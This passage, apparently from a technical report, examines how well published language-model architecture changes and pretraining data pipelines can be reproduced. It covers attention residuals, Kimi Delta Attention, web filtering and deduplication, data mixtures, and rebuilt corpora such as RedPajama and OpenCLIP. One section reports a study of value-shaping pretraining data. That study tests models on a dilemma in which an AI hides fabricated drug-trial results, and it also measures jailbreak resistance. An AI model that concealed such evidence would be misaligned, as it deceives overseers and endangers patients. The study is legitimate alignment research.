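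*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar problem in a mixture-of-experts model built by the Russian company Yandex. To study it with less computation, Yandex built a network with fewer layers of the same width, and it failed in the same way. Yandex then tried a similar limit on the values inside experts, but benchmark scores fell, so it replaced the limit with a penalty for large expert outputs. It also tried a routing method from DeepSeek-V3, which didn't stop the jumps but raised scores, so Yandex kept it. The two companies used different data and settings, so neither result shows that the other is wrong, and a team that adopts a published technique still has to test it.

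### Whether published design changes work elsewhere

In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They put all the changes into one codebase and trained models with about 220 million parameters. Only about five changes gave a meaningful improvement, according to Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. One possible explanation was that each change needed its own settings, but when Narang and colleagues tried tuning one design, 23 of 25 attempts still fell short.

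Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise in May 2026 with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes, though they count 20 because they include the unmodified baseline. Every model had about 1.2 billion parameters and a design like Llama's, and trained on the same 23 billion tokens of English text in the same order. They used the same optimiser settings throughout, without tuning them for individual changes. They compared the models mainly by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

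The team trained the baseline with three random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. The baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Given that variation, six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven were indistinguishable from the baseline.

With 19 comparisons, there would be a 62% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test even if none of the changes had any effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant, as did five of the harmful effects. The team then retrained some of the models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the results for eight of the changes, in percentage points relative to the baseline of the same size.

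| Change | What it does | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Gives no attention to tokens with a below-average share | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Moves a rescaling step in the feed-forward part | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales queries and keys before comparing them | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Also changes the curve in the feed-forward block | +0.3 | +1.7 |
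| Hyper-connections | Passes several vectors between layers instead of one | −2.0 | Training failed |
| Attention residuals | Lets each layer choose among earlier layers' outputs | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Scalable softmax | Makes attention sharper as the text gets longer | −6.2 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Computes each token's share independently | −16.1 | −18.0 |

Training with HybridNorm failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Softpick was therefore the only change that passed the corrected test and trained successfully at that size.

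The other changes may still help. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained seven models whose changes had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion, and all seven beat the baseline at the larger size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them, QK-Norm with GeGLU, had not passed even the uncorrected test at 1.2 billion. All seven comparisons share a single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would make every change look good. But the smallest gain is more than four times the variation measured at the smaller size. It seems likely that several of these changes help a little and that the first test was too small to detect it.

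The evidence for Softpick is also weaker than it appears after the correction. The main test treats the standard deviation from three baseline runs as if it were exact. A stricter test that also uses three Softpick runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by the 19 comparisons and would not pass. Some details of the paper also conflict. Scalable softmax reportedly lost 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every benchmark, with no large drop on any of them, but such losses cannot average 6.2 points. The very large failures are well beyond chance, but their explanations need more checking.

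Such a test may also fail because of the implementation. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of hyper-connections because their code did not give the full version access to everything it needed. DeepSeek-V4 uses a different version. DeepSeek found that ordinary hyper-connections often made training unstable in deep networks, so it required the matrix that mixes the vectors to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. This prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. In *Multi-Gate Residuals*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a light version of this design on 10 billion tokens of public web text. It lowered the final loss by 0.030 in a model with 120 million parameters and by 0.023 in one with 350 million. These results give modest support to one of V4's main ideas, and obtaining them required none of DeepSeek's data.

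Developers often don't run such comparisons, or at least don't publish them. Of the 40 release reports that Türkoğlu examined, 28 presented some part of the architecture or training as new, making 73 claims in total. For 19 of these claims, the developer had trained models with and without the change at the same size and on the same data. Another 20 rested on comparisons that changed other things at the same time, and 34 had no comparison. Only four of the 28 reports included tests of every claim they made. Two models classified the type of evidence for the claims, and their labels matched only moderately well (a kappa of 0.67 on the claims that both listed). Seven of the 19 controlled cases depended on a third model's label. Human checking could change the count of 19, but probably not enough to make controlled tests the norm.

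### Attention residuals

Of the changes Zhao and colleagues tested, attention residuals gave the result that is hardest to interpret. They lowered scores by more than 6 points at both sizes, yet the company that invented them uses them in its largest model.

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads the total. Every earlier output therefore counts equally. As the total grows with depth, later layers have to produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, proposed an alternative in the Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026). Each layer l has a learned vector wₗ and reads a weighted average of the outputs vᵢ of all the earlier layers:

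hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(wₗ · norm(vᵢ)).

Here norm rescales each output so that large ones don't automatically get the most weight, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. A layer can draw mainly on, say, the third layer and hardly at all on the tenth. Keeping every output takes a lot of resources when a model is spread over many chips, so Moonshot also designed a block version. It adds up the outputs within each group of layers, as usual, and lets later layers weight the group totals separately. Using about eight groups kept most of the benefit.

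Moonshot found that the block version of attention residuals reached the same loss as standard models trained with 1.25 times as much computation. It also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Attention residuals improved that model's results on every task Moonshot tested.

Model size cannot explain why Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, because there are now positive results in models both smaller and larger than those in which they saw a large negative effect. Zheng and colleagues tested attention residuals as a rival to their own method, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the benefit. The full version lowered the loss by 0.037 at both 120 million and 350 million parameters and by 0.029 at 770 million, whereas chance variation between runs of the 300-million-parameter model in the previous section was about 0.008. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*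 reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by about 3 points.

One proposed explanation for the negative result is that attention residuals may need a large mixture-of-experts model, but the small models that benefited had no experts. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the result either, since those models trained on less than half as many tokens. The choice of version doesn't seem to matter, because both the full and block versions helped. The choice of metric doesn't explain the result, because in the negative test the loss rose by 0.33, or 13%, and benchmark scores also fell.

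Among the remaining details of the code and training settings, one difference is how the vectors wₗ are initialised. Raschka, in an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, notes that starting them at zero gives every earlier output the same weight at first. Zhao and colleagues instead drew each entry at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, which makes little difference. The product with a normalised vector of d entries then varies by about 0.02 × √d, and their code divides it by √d, which leaves 0.02. Since exp(0.02) is about 1.02, the starting weights differ from one another by only about 2%.

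Zhao and colleagues' code divides by √d, which Moonshot's formula does not, although they describe the code as a line-by-line match. In their smaller model √d is about 45, so wₗ must grow about 45 times as large to produce the same preference for one layer over another, which could slow learning. But Zheng and colleagues also divide by √d in a closely related method, and it trains well.

A more likely cause is how the parts connect. Moonshot computes a new weighted average before the attention part of each layer and another before the feed-forward part. Zhao and colleagues describe replacing the running total only after attention and including the current layer's own output in the average. The optimiser may matter too. Zheng and colleagues used Muon for the weight matrices, as Yandex did for its final model, while Zhao and colleagues used AdamW with settings chosen for standard networks.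 To separate these explanations, someone could put the code printed in Moonshot's report into Zhao and colleagues' setup and change one thing at a time.

For now, the negative result is good evidence that this implementation fails with these settings, but weak evidence against the idea itself. It is still a useful warning, because the team had a written formula, said they intended to follow it exactly, and got a much worse model.

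### Kimi Delta Attention and the evidence from strong models

Kimi Delta Attention, another of Moonshot's designs, has a more consistent record. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a single matrix S of fixed size. For each new token, the network first fades the old contents, S′ = Diag(α)·S, where α holds a separate fading rate for each row. It then looks up what S′ has stored under the new token's key k, compares this with the new value v, and writes in the difference:

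S = S′ + βk(v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ.

The number β controls how strongly the new value replaces the old one. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method used in some of Alibaba's Qwen models, works the same way but has only one fading rate for the whole matrix.

Yandex compared the two in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by roughly 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 5 points on MMLU-Pro. The final model uses it in 36 of its 48 layers and ordinary attention in the other 12. In *Complex KDA*, an academic group (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested it with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The extension did about as well as the original and better than standard transformers.

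These results are good evidence that the design works outside Moonshot. But Zhao and colleagues left out methods of this type, so Kimi Delta Attention has never been put through the test that attention residuals failed. Yandex also compared it with a closely related method, so Yandex's figures show the benefit of separate fading rates but not how the method compares with using ordinary attention in every layer.

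Both designs are in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot launched in July 2026. The launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) reports that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2. It attributes the gain to the two designs, a sparser mixture of experts, and improved training and data. If attention residuals still improved efficiency by a factor of 1.25 at that size, and the gains multiplied, the other changes would account for a factor of two. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this estimate, because the announcement does not report each change's contribution separately.

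K3 shows that a network with both designs can train successfully at a very large size. This is useful evidence because three of the 13 models that Zhao and colleagues trained at 3 billion parameters broke down. Moonshot's use of the designs also suggests that it thought their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. K3's success does not show how much either design helped, or even that both did, because better data or more training could outweigh a harmful component. Türkoğlu therefore calls a change's presence in a successful model weak evidence that the change helped. Adoption by several companies adds little if they copied one another. Yandex's use of both designs is more informative because the company first compared models with and without them.

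Yandex also compared the effect of its architecture with the effects of its data and optimiser settings. It trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used an existing Alibaba design and Yandex's older data, and each later model added one group of improvements. The average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 66.9 with the new data, to 68.6 with the new architecture, and to 69.1 with the new optimiser settings. The new data accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain and improved all 13 reported scores, although the order of the steps may have affected the size of each gain, and Yandex had built some of the new data to fill gaps that its own benchmarks revealed.

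## What the missing data determines

Suppose two copies of the same untrained network are trained with the same tokenizer, settings and amount of computation, but one learns from English web pages and the other from program code with Chinese comments. An engineer could calculate most of their running costs from the architecture report without knowing which copy was which, because both have the same number of parameters, operations per token and maximum text length. But the first can continue a news article, the second can complete a sorting function, and neither can do the other's task well.

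Data also affect some properties that look like matters of design. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Arcee built the tokenizer for its open-weight model Trinity Large before the multilingual part of the corpus was ready. A token of Chinese text covers 1.38 characters on average, compared with 1.54 for DeepSeek's tokenizer, so Trinity needs about 12% more tokens for the same Chinese text. Training stability can depend on the data too. When Microsoft AI trained a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, the early jumps in loss mostly affected code (*MAI-Thinking-1*). The design limits the context length, but a model still has to learn to use it. After Arcee improved the data and settings for long-context training, its smallest model's score on a test of finding items in very long texts rose from 0.55 to 0.86.

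*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares two 13-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931, and the other on modern web text. talkie-lm has released the web model as *talkie-web-13b-base* for such comparisons. The two did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. The 1930 model did worse on tests of knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when the team dropped questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930. The gap in programming was much wider. Even with example programs in the prompt, models trained on the old text solved only problems that needed a single line or a small edit to an example.

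The team suspects that scanning errors explain part of the remaining gap. In a controlled test, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions of the same works. A simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%. Two teams with the same books can therefore end up with very different training data.

### How filtering changes a model

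In 2024, two large projects measured the effect of web filtering by keeping the model fixed and changing only the corpus. In one of them, *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and tested each processing step. For every version of the corpus, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples and compared the average scores. They trained more than 70 models in all.

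Their most surprising result concerned deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of snapshots, and the same page can appear in many of them. After basic filtering, 96 snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens of English. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots left 4 trillion tokens and worked little better than removing none. Removing them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion and gave results that matched RefinedWeb, a strong public corpus. To find out why, the team examined a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text when duplicates were removed across snapshots. A model trained on the discarded text did better than one trained on what was left, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Presumably the better pages had reappeared in later snapshots, so the procedure deleted their 2013 copies.

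*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of test into a public competition. Participants choose text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and train a model on it with a fixed recipe. The organisers ran 416 experiments and found that the quality classifier was the most important step. Changing only the details of this filter moved the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model between 35% and 44%. The best design changes in Zhao and colleagues' study raised average scores by less than two points, though on different tests. The best classifier was a simple one that looked at words and word pairs, but the team had carefully chosen its examples of good and bad text. A developer could therefore describe the classifier's program fully without disclosing the examples that made it effective.

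The final DataComp-LM corpus contains 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool it was drawn from. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much training computation.

More recent work has looked at an earlier step, extracting the readable text from a web page's code. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) applied three common extraction programs to the same pages and then used the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. Average benchmark scores barely differed, and repeated runs of the smaller models suggested that the differences were mostly chance. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also found similar averages for these three programs, between 44.0% and 44.7%, but only 40.6% for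 the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

Scores on specific skills differed much more. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which 20% of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked them questions about tables. The models scored 11.9%, 3.7% or 1.6%, depending on which program had extracted the text. The program that led to the lowest score usually deletes tables. A team could therefore match the original model's average score and still have a model that is much worse at one task. An auditor who guessed the wrong extraction program would be wrong about which pages the model had learned from.

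### Mixture and repetition

After filtering, developers choose the data mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents this mixture as a set of sampling weights that add up to one. If a source has weight k and contains N distinct tokens, a training run of D tokens goes through it kD/N times on average. Giving a small source more weight therefore means repeating it more often.

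Training a full-size model on every possible data mixture would be too expensive, so developers usually compare candidates on small models and assume that the ranking will hold at full size. The DataComp-LM experiments support this assumption for filtering methods. Scores at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at about 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98 with scores at 7 billion.

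But Microsoft AI found a case in which the ranking of two data mixtures reversed. It trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, and changed only the proportions of the data sources. One mixture was about half code, while the other had much more science, engineering and mathematics. The science-heavy mixture did better on unseen scientific text in small models and early in the large run. About halfway through that run, the code-heavy mixture overtook it and stayed ahead.

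Microsoft suspects two sources of high-quality scientific text that contained many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one, or about 2.4 trillion tokens against 60 billion. This explanation is based on a single pair of runs, and Microsoft did not report a test of those two sources alone, but it is plausible because a model learns less from repetitive text as training continues. The DataComp-LM comparisons used at most 138 billion tokens, so they could easily have been too short to show such an effect. Outsiders who use small experiments to choose a mixture could miss it for the same reason.

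Repetition also matters when text is scarce. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained small models on ever smaller samples of their corpora. Combining the pages from all three extraction programs provided more distinct text, which helped more as the samples shrank. Microsoft allowed no dataset to repeat more than eight times in its final mixture.

### When the model sees the text

A team with the right text in the right proportions would still need to know when in training to use it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested how this timing affects a model's values. They wrote a list of values and had a language model use it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. The reflections increased the token count by only 0.55%.

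The team then trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One learned from the reflections throughout pretraining, one only near the end, and one not at all. The first two learned from the same tokens, and all versions went through the same post-training.

The team then gave the models moral dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version, and 18 points less often than the version without reflections. Adding the reflections late therefore did not help on this test. It did help the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), where the late version did at least as well as the early one.

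The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the example answers used in post-training expressed the same values in the same style as the reflections, and it largely disappeared with ordinary answers. But the post-training examples could not explain all of the behaviour. In another test, the team removed every example that cited a particular item on the list of values. The early version still cited the missing item at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the version without reflections never did.

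These models are small and often hedged when they wrote freely, so Minder and colleagues inferred their choices from the probabilities the models gave each option. But the gap between early and late exposure on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a smaller experiment to 19 in this one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that changes to pretraining data improved models' scores on tests of misalignment both before and after post-training. Islam and Zaman cite the reflections experiment to argue that an account of post-training cannot replace one of pretraining. Its results also mean that two teams could use the same documents and post-training and still produce models with different dispositions.

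### What "filtered Common Crawl" leaves open

Suppose a developer describes its web data as English text from Common Crawl, with duplicates removed and good pages selected by a classifier. To rebuild the corpus, another team would have to choose the snapshots, the extraction program, the definition of a duplicate, the classifier and the score a page needs to pass. The table shows how much two reasonable sets of choices can differ.

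| Step | Strict settings | Loose settings |
|---|---|---|
| English text after basic filtering | 36 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens |
| Deduplication | Across all snapshots: 4 trillion | Within each snapshot: 20 trillion |
| Quality classifier | Keeps the top 11%: 0.44 trillion | Keeps the top 30%: 6 trillion |
| Share of the starting text | 1.2% | 17% |

The token counts before the classifier step come from Penedo and colleagues. Li, Gardner and colleagues used the 11% cutoff for the DataComp-LM pipeline, and Microsoft kept the top 30% of its general English web pages. Combining these figures assumes that the pages that pass are of average length. On that assumption, the loose settings keep almost 14 times as much text as the strict ones, although the developer's description fits both. Even if the larger corpus contained every page in the smaller one, 93% of its text would be missing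 from the smaller one.

The word "deduplicated" leaves more settings open. Penedo and colleagues' program computes 112 short fingerprints from the five-word sequences on each page and divides them into 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If s is the similarity of the pages' sets of five-word sequences, from 0 to 1, each fingerprint matches with probability s. The chance of catching the pair is then

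1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is 77% when s is 0.75 and 5% when it is 0.5. A team that chose larger or smaller groups would remove different pages.

A statement that the developer gave smaller languages more weight is just as imprecise. As Chen and colleagues explain, a common method raises each language's share of the corpus to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a corpus is 90% English and 10% Swahili, Swahili gets 18% of the training text when T is 1.43 and 34% when T is 3.33. Developers of well-known multilingual models have used both values.

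Developers can also be wrong about their own data. Levine and colleagues meant to exclude everything written after 1930, but their filter missed some later text, from which their model learned some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations.

### Data that outsiders cannot collect again

With all the settings, outsiders could rebuild much of the public part of a corpus. Anyone can get Common Crawl's snapshots and public code on GitHub, although some of the code will have changed or disappeared. Outsiders cannot obtain other material, however well the developer describes it.

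A company with its own crawler may have copies of pages that are in no public archive. Microsoft fetched about 1.2 trillion pages and followed robots.txt, the file where a site's owner states what crawlers may copy. A team that follows the same rules cannot fetch a page now if the owner has since deleted it or closed the site to crawlers. After filtering, Microsoft had about 4.6 billion general English pages from its own crawl and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl. Some of the 4.6 billion may also be in Common Crawl, because Microsoft removed duplicates between the two collections.

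Another team could in principle buy rights to the same books and journals, but it would have to know what Microsoft bought, and those contracts are confidential. The team could not get the user logs, because only Microsoft has them.

Reinforcement learning also depends on private tasks and graders, and replacements would reward different attempts. This matters a lot for Microsoft's model, which learned to reason at this stage without examples of reasoning to imitate.

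To recreate synthetic text, outsiders need access to the model and prompts that produced it. Minder and colleagues identified the model they used, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and released their data. If a developer used an unreleased model, outsiders can only produce text of the same general kind.

### Two fuller descriptions

Microsoft describes its pretraining data in far more detail than DeepSeek did for V4. It gives cutoff dates for each type of source, page counts after many of the filtering steps, and this breakdown of the 30 trillion training tokens:

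| Source | Share of training | Training tokens (trillions) | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

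Code makes up more than half of the training text and would be the easiest large part to rebuild. Most of it comes from public GitHub repositories, and Microsoft gives many of its rules for selecting it, such as rejecting files longer than 30,000 characters and using only the latest 10,000 recorded changes in each repository. A well-funded team could probably build a close match, although it would have to replace Microsoft's quality scores with its own.

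The rest would be much harder. Microsoft used its web text only 0.55 times on average, so even someone with all 8.1 trillion tokens would not know which ones the model was trained on. Microsoft keeps its detector for AI-written text private. It also withholds the full list of datasets and providers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons".

The seven rows of the table also combine hundreds of sources. In Microsoft's earlier experiment, two scientific sources may have reversed the ranking of the mixtures. A team that knew only the total share of scientific text would have had no reason to limit those two. Microsoft's description is therefore detailed enough to build a corpus with similar proportions, and perhaps to match some scores, but too coarse to rebuild the original corpus or give much confidence that a new model would behave the same way.

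Arcee's description of Trinity Large is less useful for rebuilding. The data company DatologyAI prepared a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained on 17 trillion in three phases, in the ratio 13:4:3. Sirovatka and colleagues list 14 target languages besides English but give no shares for languages or subjects. They say every phase used the same mixture, but also that later phases contained more mathematics and code, and they don't say how much more.

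DatologyAI also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion by rewriting web pages. If all of it went into the corpus, it made up about 40% of the total. The data section does not identify the original pages, the prompts or the model that rewrote them, so outsiders could not recreate this part even if they had the rest.

Arcee is much more precise about how it fed documents to the network. The team worried that long documents were filling too many consecutive batches, so before the last phase it began drawing pieces of documents at random from a buffer of 8,192 documents per chip. The unevenness within batches fell about fourfold, although the data mixture changed at the same time. Another team could copy this procedure closely, but it would have to use different documents.

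## Rebuilding a pretraining corpus from a description

Teams that want to reproduce a published model but can't get its training data build a substitute corpus. They list what the developer reported about the data, note what is missing, and fill the gaps from public sources. They then train small models to compare filters and mixtures, and use scaling laws to predict how the best candidates will perform at full size. Finally, they train the large model, compare its scores with the original's, and revise whatever fell short.

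### Listing the gaps

In 2023, Together AI and its partners set out to rebuild the training data of Llama 1. Meta's report had named the seven sources and their shares, and described each source in roughly a paragraph. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) recorded which details Meta had left out and how they filled those gaps.

| Source | What Meta stated | What Meta left open | What the RedPajama team did |
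|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Five snapshots from 2017 to 2020; a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites | Which snapshots; the classifier's design; the score a page needed | Took five snapshots from 2019 to 2023; trained a simple word-based classifier on 300,000 pages; set the passing score to match Meta's token count |
| GitHub | Projects under three permissive licences, without low-quality files | The rules for low quality | Wrote its own, such as no line over 1,000 characters |
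| Wikipedia | Copies from June to August 2022, in 20 languages | The exact copy | Used one from March 2023 |
| Books | Project Gutenberg and a collection called Books3 | How to find duplicates | Used a standard near-duplicate method; later withdrew Books3 over copyright |

The finished corpus has 1.2 trillion tokens. The team sensibly chose the passing score to match Meta's token count, but the count would then have matched even if the team had started from the wrong pages, so they could not use the count to detect that mistake. In fact, three of the corpus's five snapshots date from after the period Meta gave.

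### Choosing a mixture with small models

If the developer doesn't give the proportions of the data sources, the team has to find its own. Chen and colleagues define the best mixture as the k that minimises L(θ(k)), where θ(k) is the model's weights after training on k and L is the loss on held-out text. In practice, they approximate this mixture with small models.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that develops the fully open Olmo models, has published a detailed version of this method. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from a different random mixture of data. Their rule of thumb was five models per category of data, so 24 web topics require 120 models, which together use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of the final 32-billion-parameter model. For each test task, they fitted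 a formula that predicts the result from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average result, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times.

The limit on repetition caps the share of the corpus that a small source can fill. FineMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, contributed 34 billion distinct tokens. With seven passes, it could fill at most 4% of a 5.9-trillion-token corpus. Ai2 gave it 2.6%, which took about four and a half passes.

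Small models answer many exam questions no better than chance, so their accuracy can't show which mixture is best. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured a model's loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen web mixture lowered this figure by 0.056 on average, although it rose on 13 of the 54 tasks. Training loss is a poor guide to the best mixture because, as *OLMoE* (2024) points out, a lower loss may only mean that a corpus is easier to learn.

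When Ai2 made its tests emphasise mathematics, coding or question answering, the search returned different mixtures. A team that uses this method to replace an undisclosed corpus will therefore move towards the mixture that scores best on its own tests, and that mixture may be quite unlike the original developer's.

To predict results at full size, a team can train models of several sizes on each candidate corpus and fit a scaling law, such as

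L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the team fits E, A, B, α and β to the small runs. It then picks the corpus with the lowest predicted loss at the target size, measured on the same held-out text for every candidate. The prediction can still fail if something new happens in a long run, as when Microsoft's two mixtures swapped places halfway through training.

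Ai2 separately tested the specialised data used at the end of training. It continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics it tried 25 sources in 80 such runs, some with variations on this set-up. It also tested complete 100-billion-token mixtures in five rounds, adding promising sources between rounds. A corpus can also be revised after release. *Dolma* (2024) reports that an updated version of Ai2's earlier corpus significantly improved scores with the model held constant.

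### Two attempts at Llama 1

The RedPajama team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, RedPajama-INCITE, on 1 trillion tokens of its corpus. The model averaged 43.1 on HELM, a collection of 16 tests, compared with 47.2 for Llama 7B. Weber and colleagues suggest the model scored lower because their corpus probably differed from Meta's and because they trained on a supercomputer with older chips. Those chips lacked the number format that keeps modern training stable, so the team had to use another format and a lower learning rate.

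A second project, OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, trained on the same corpus without that handicap. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley used Google's chips and Meta's published settings, and changed only the data. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55% on 21 measures, and Llama 7B averaged 53%. That lead comes entirely from two measures, and the models are practically level on the other 19. One of the two looks suspicious, a score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Llama gets 36% and OpenLLaMA 63% under one scoring rule, but they get 73% and 72% under another. Geng and Liu dropped two tests on which their model did suspiciously well, because the questions may have been in the corpus.

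RedPajama-INCITE probably trailed Llama on this kind of test as well. Weber and colleagues report that both models averaged 68.8% on eight tests, but their Llama score for one of them, ARC-easy, seems to be wrong. They list 52.5%, which matches the score Geng and Liu report under a different scoring rule. Under the rule Weber and colleagues name, Geng and Liu report 68%, which would put Llama about two points ahead on average.

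The same corpus therefore produced one model that matched Llama and another that scored a few points lower. This suggests the chips and the learning rate caused more of RedPajama-INCITE's gap than the data did, although each team trained only one model of this size.

### GPT-2 and CLIP

OpenAI disclosed how it selected the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages. That left about 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University followed the same procedure that year. Their corpus, OpenWebText, also has about 8 million documents and takes up 38 gigabytes. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, and reported similar results on most tests of predicting text.

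OpenWebText still differs noticeably from WebText, the GPT-2 training corpus it was built to reproduce. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the small training program nanoGPT, measured a loss of 3.12 for the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText. Further training on OpenWebText lowered the model's loss to about 2.85, roughly what the same architecture reaches when trained from scratch on that corpus. Karpathy attributes the drop to the difference between the corpora, though some of it may come from the additional training.

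CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with captions. OpenAI described the 400 million training pairs only briefly. It searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and names from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. It published neither the pairs nor the list of queries.

The volunteer group LAION took images and their captions from Common Crawl and used OpenAI's released CLIP model to discard pairs that matched poorly. Like OpenFold's predicted structures, its substitute data therefore depended on the model it was meant to help reproduce. The OpenCLIP project trained OpenAI's network designs on 400 million of these pairs and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without training on the labels. A small version got 62.9% right, compared with 63.2% for OpenAI's model. A larger version got 72.8%, compared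 with 75.5%, but came close to OpenAI's score when trained on 2.3 billion pairs. The researchers later found that OpenAI's models did relatively better at classifying images and OpenCLIP's at finding the image that fits a caption, which they attributed to the training data.

In 2023 Hu Xu and colleagues at Meta followed OpenAI's description much more closely. For MetaCLIP they rebuilt the list of 500,000 queries, matched it against captions from Common Crawl and applied the limit of 20,000 pairs per query, without using CLIP as a filter. With 400 million pairs and OpenAI's training settings, a mid-sized version got 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's. Accuracy fell when the team removed the limit, even though this quadrupled the number of pairs. OpenAI had described the limit in only a few words, but it was evidently an important part of the method.

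### Synthetic text without the prompts

Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a small language model from 2023, mainly on about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text generated by another model. Microsoft described the general approach and said it started from 20,000 topics, but released neither the text nor the prompts.

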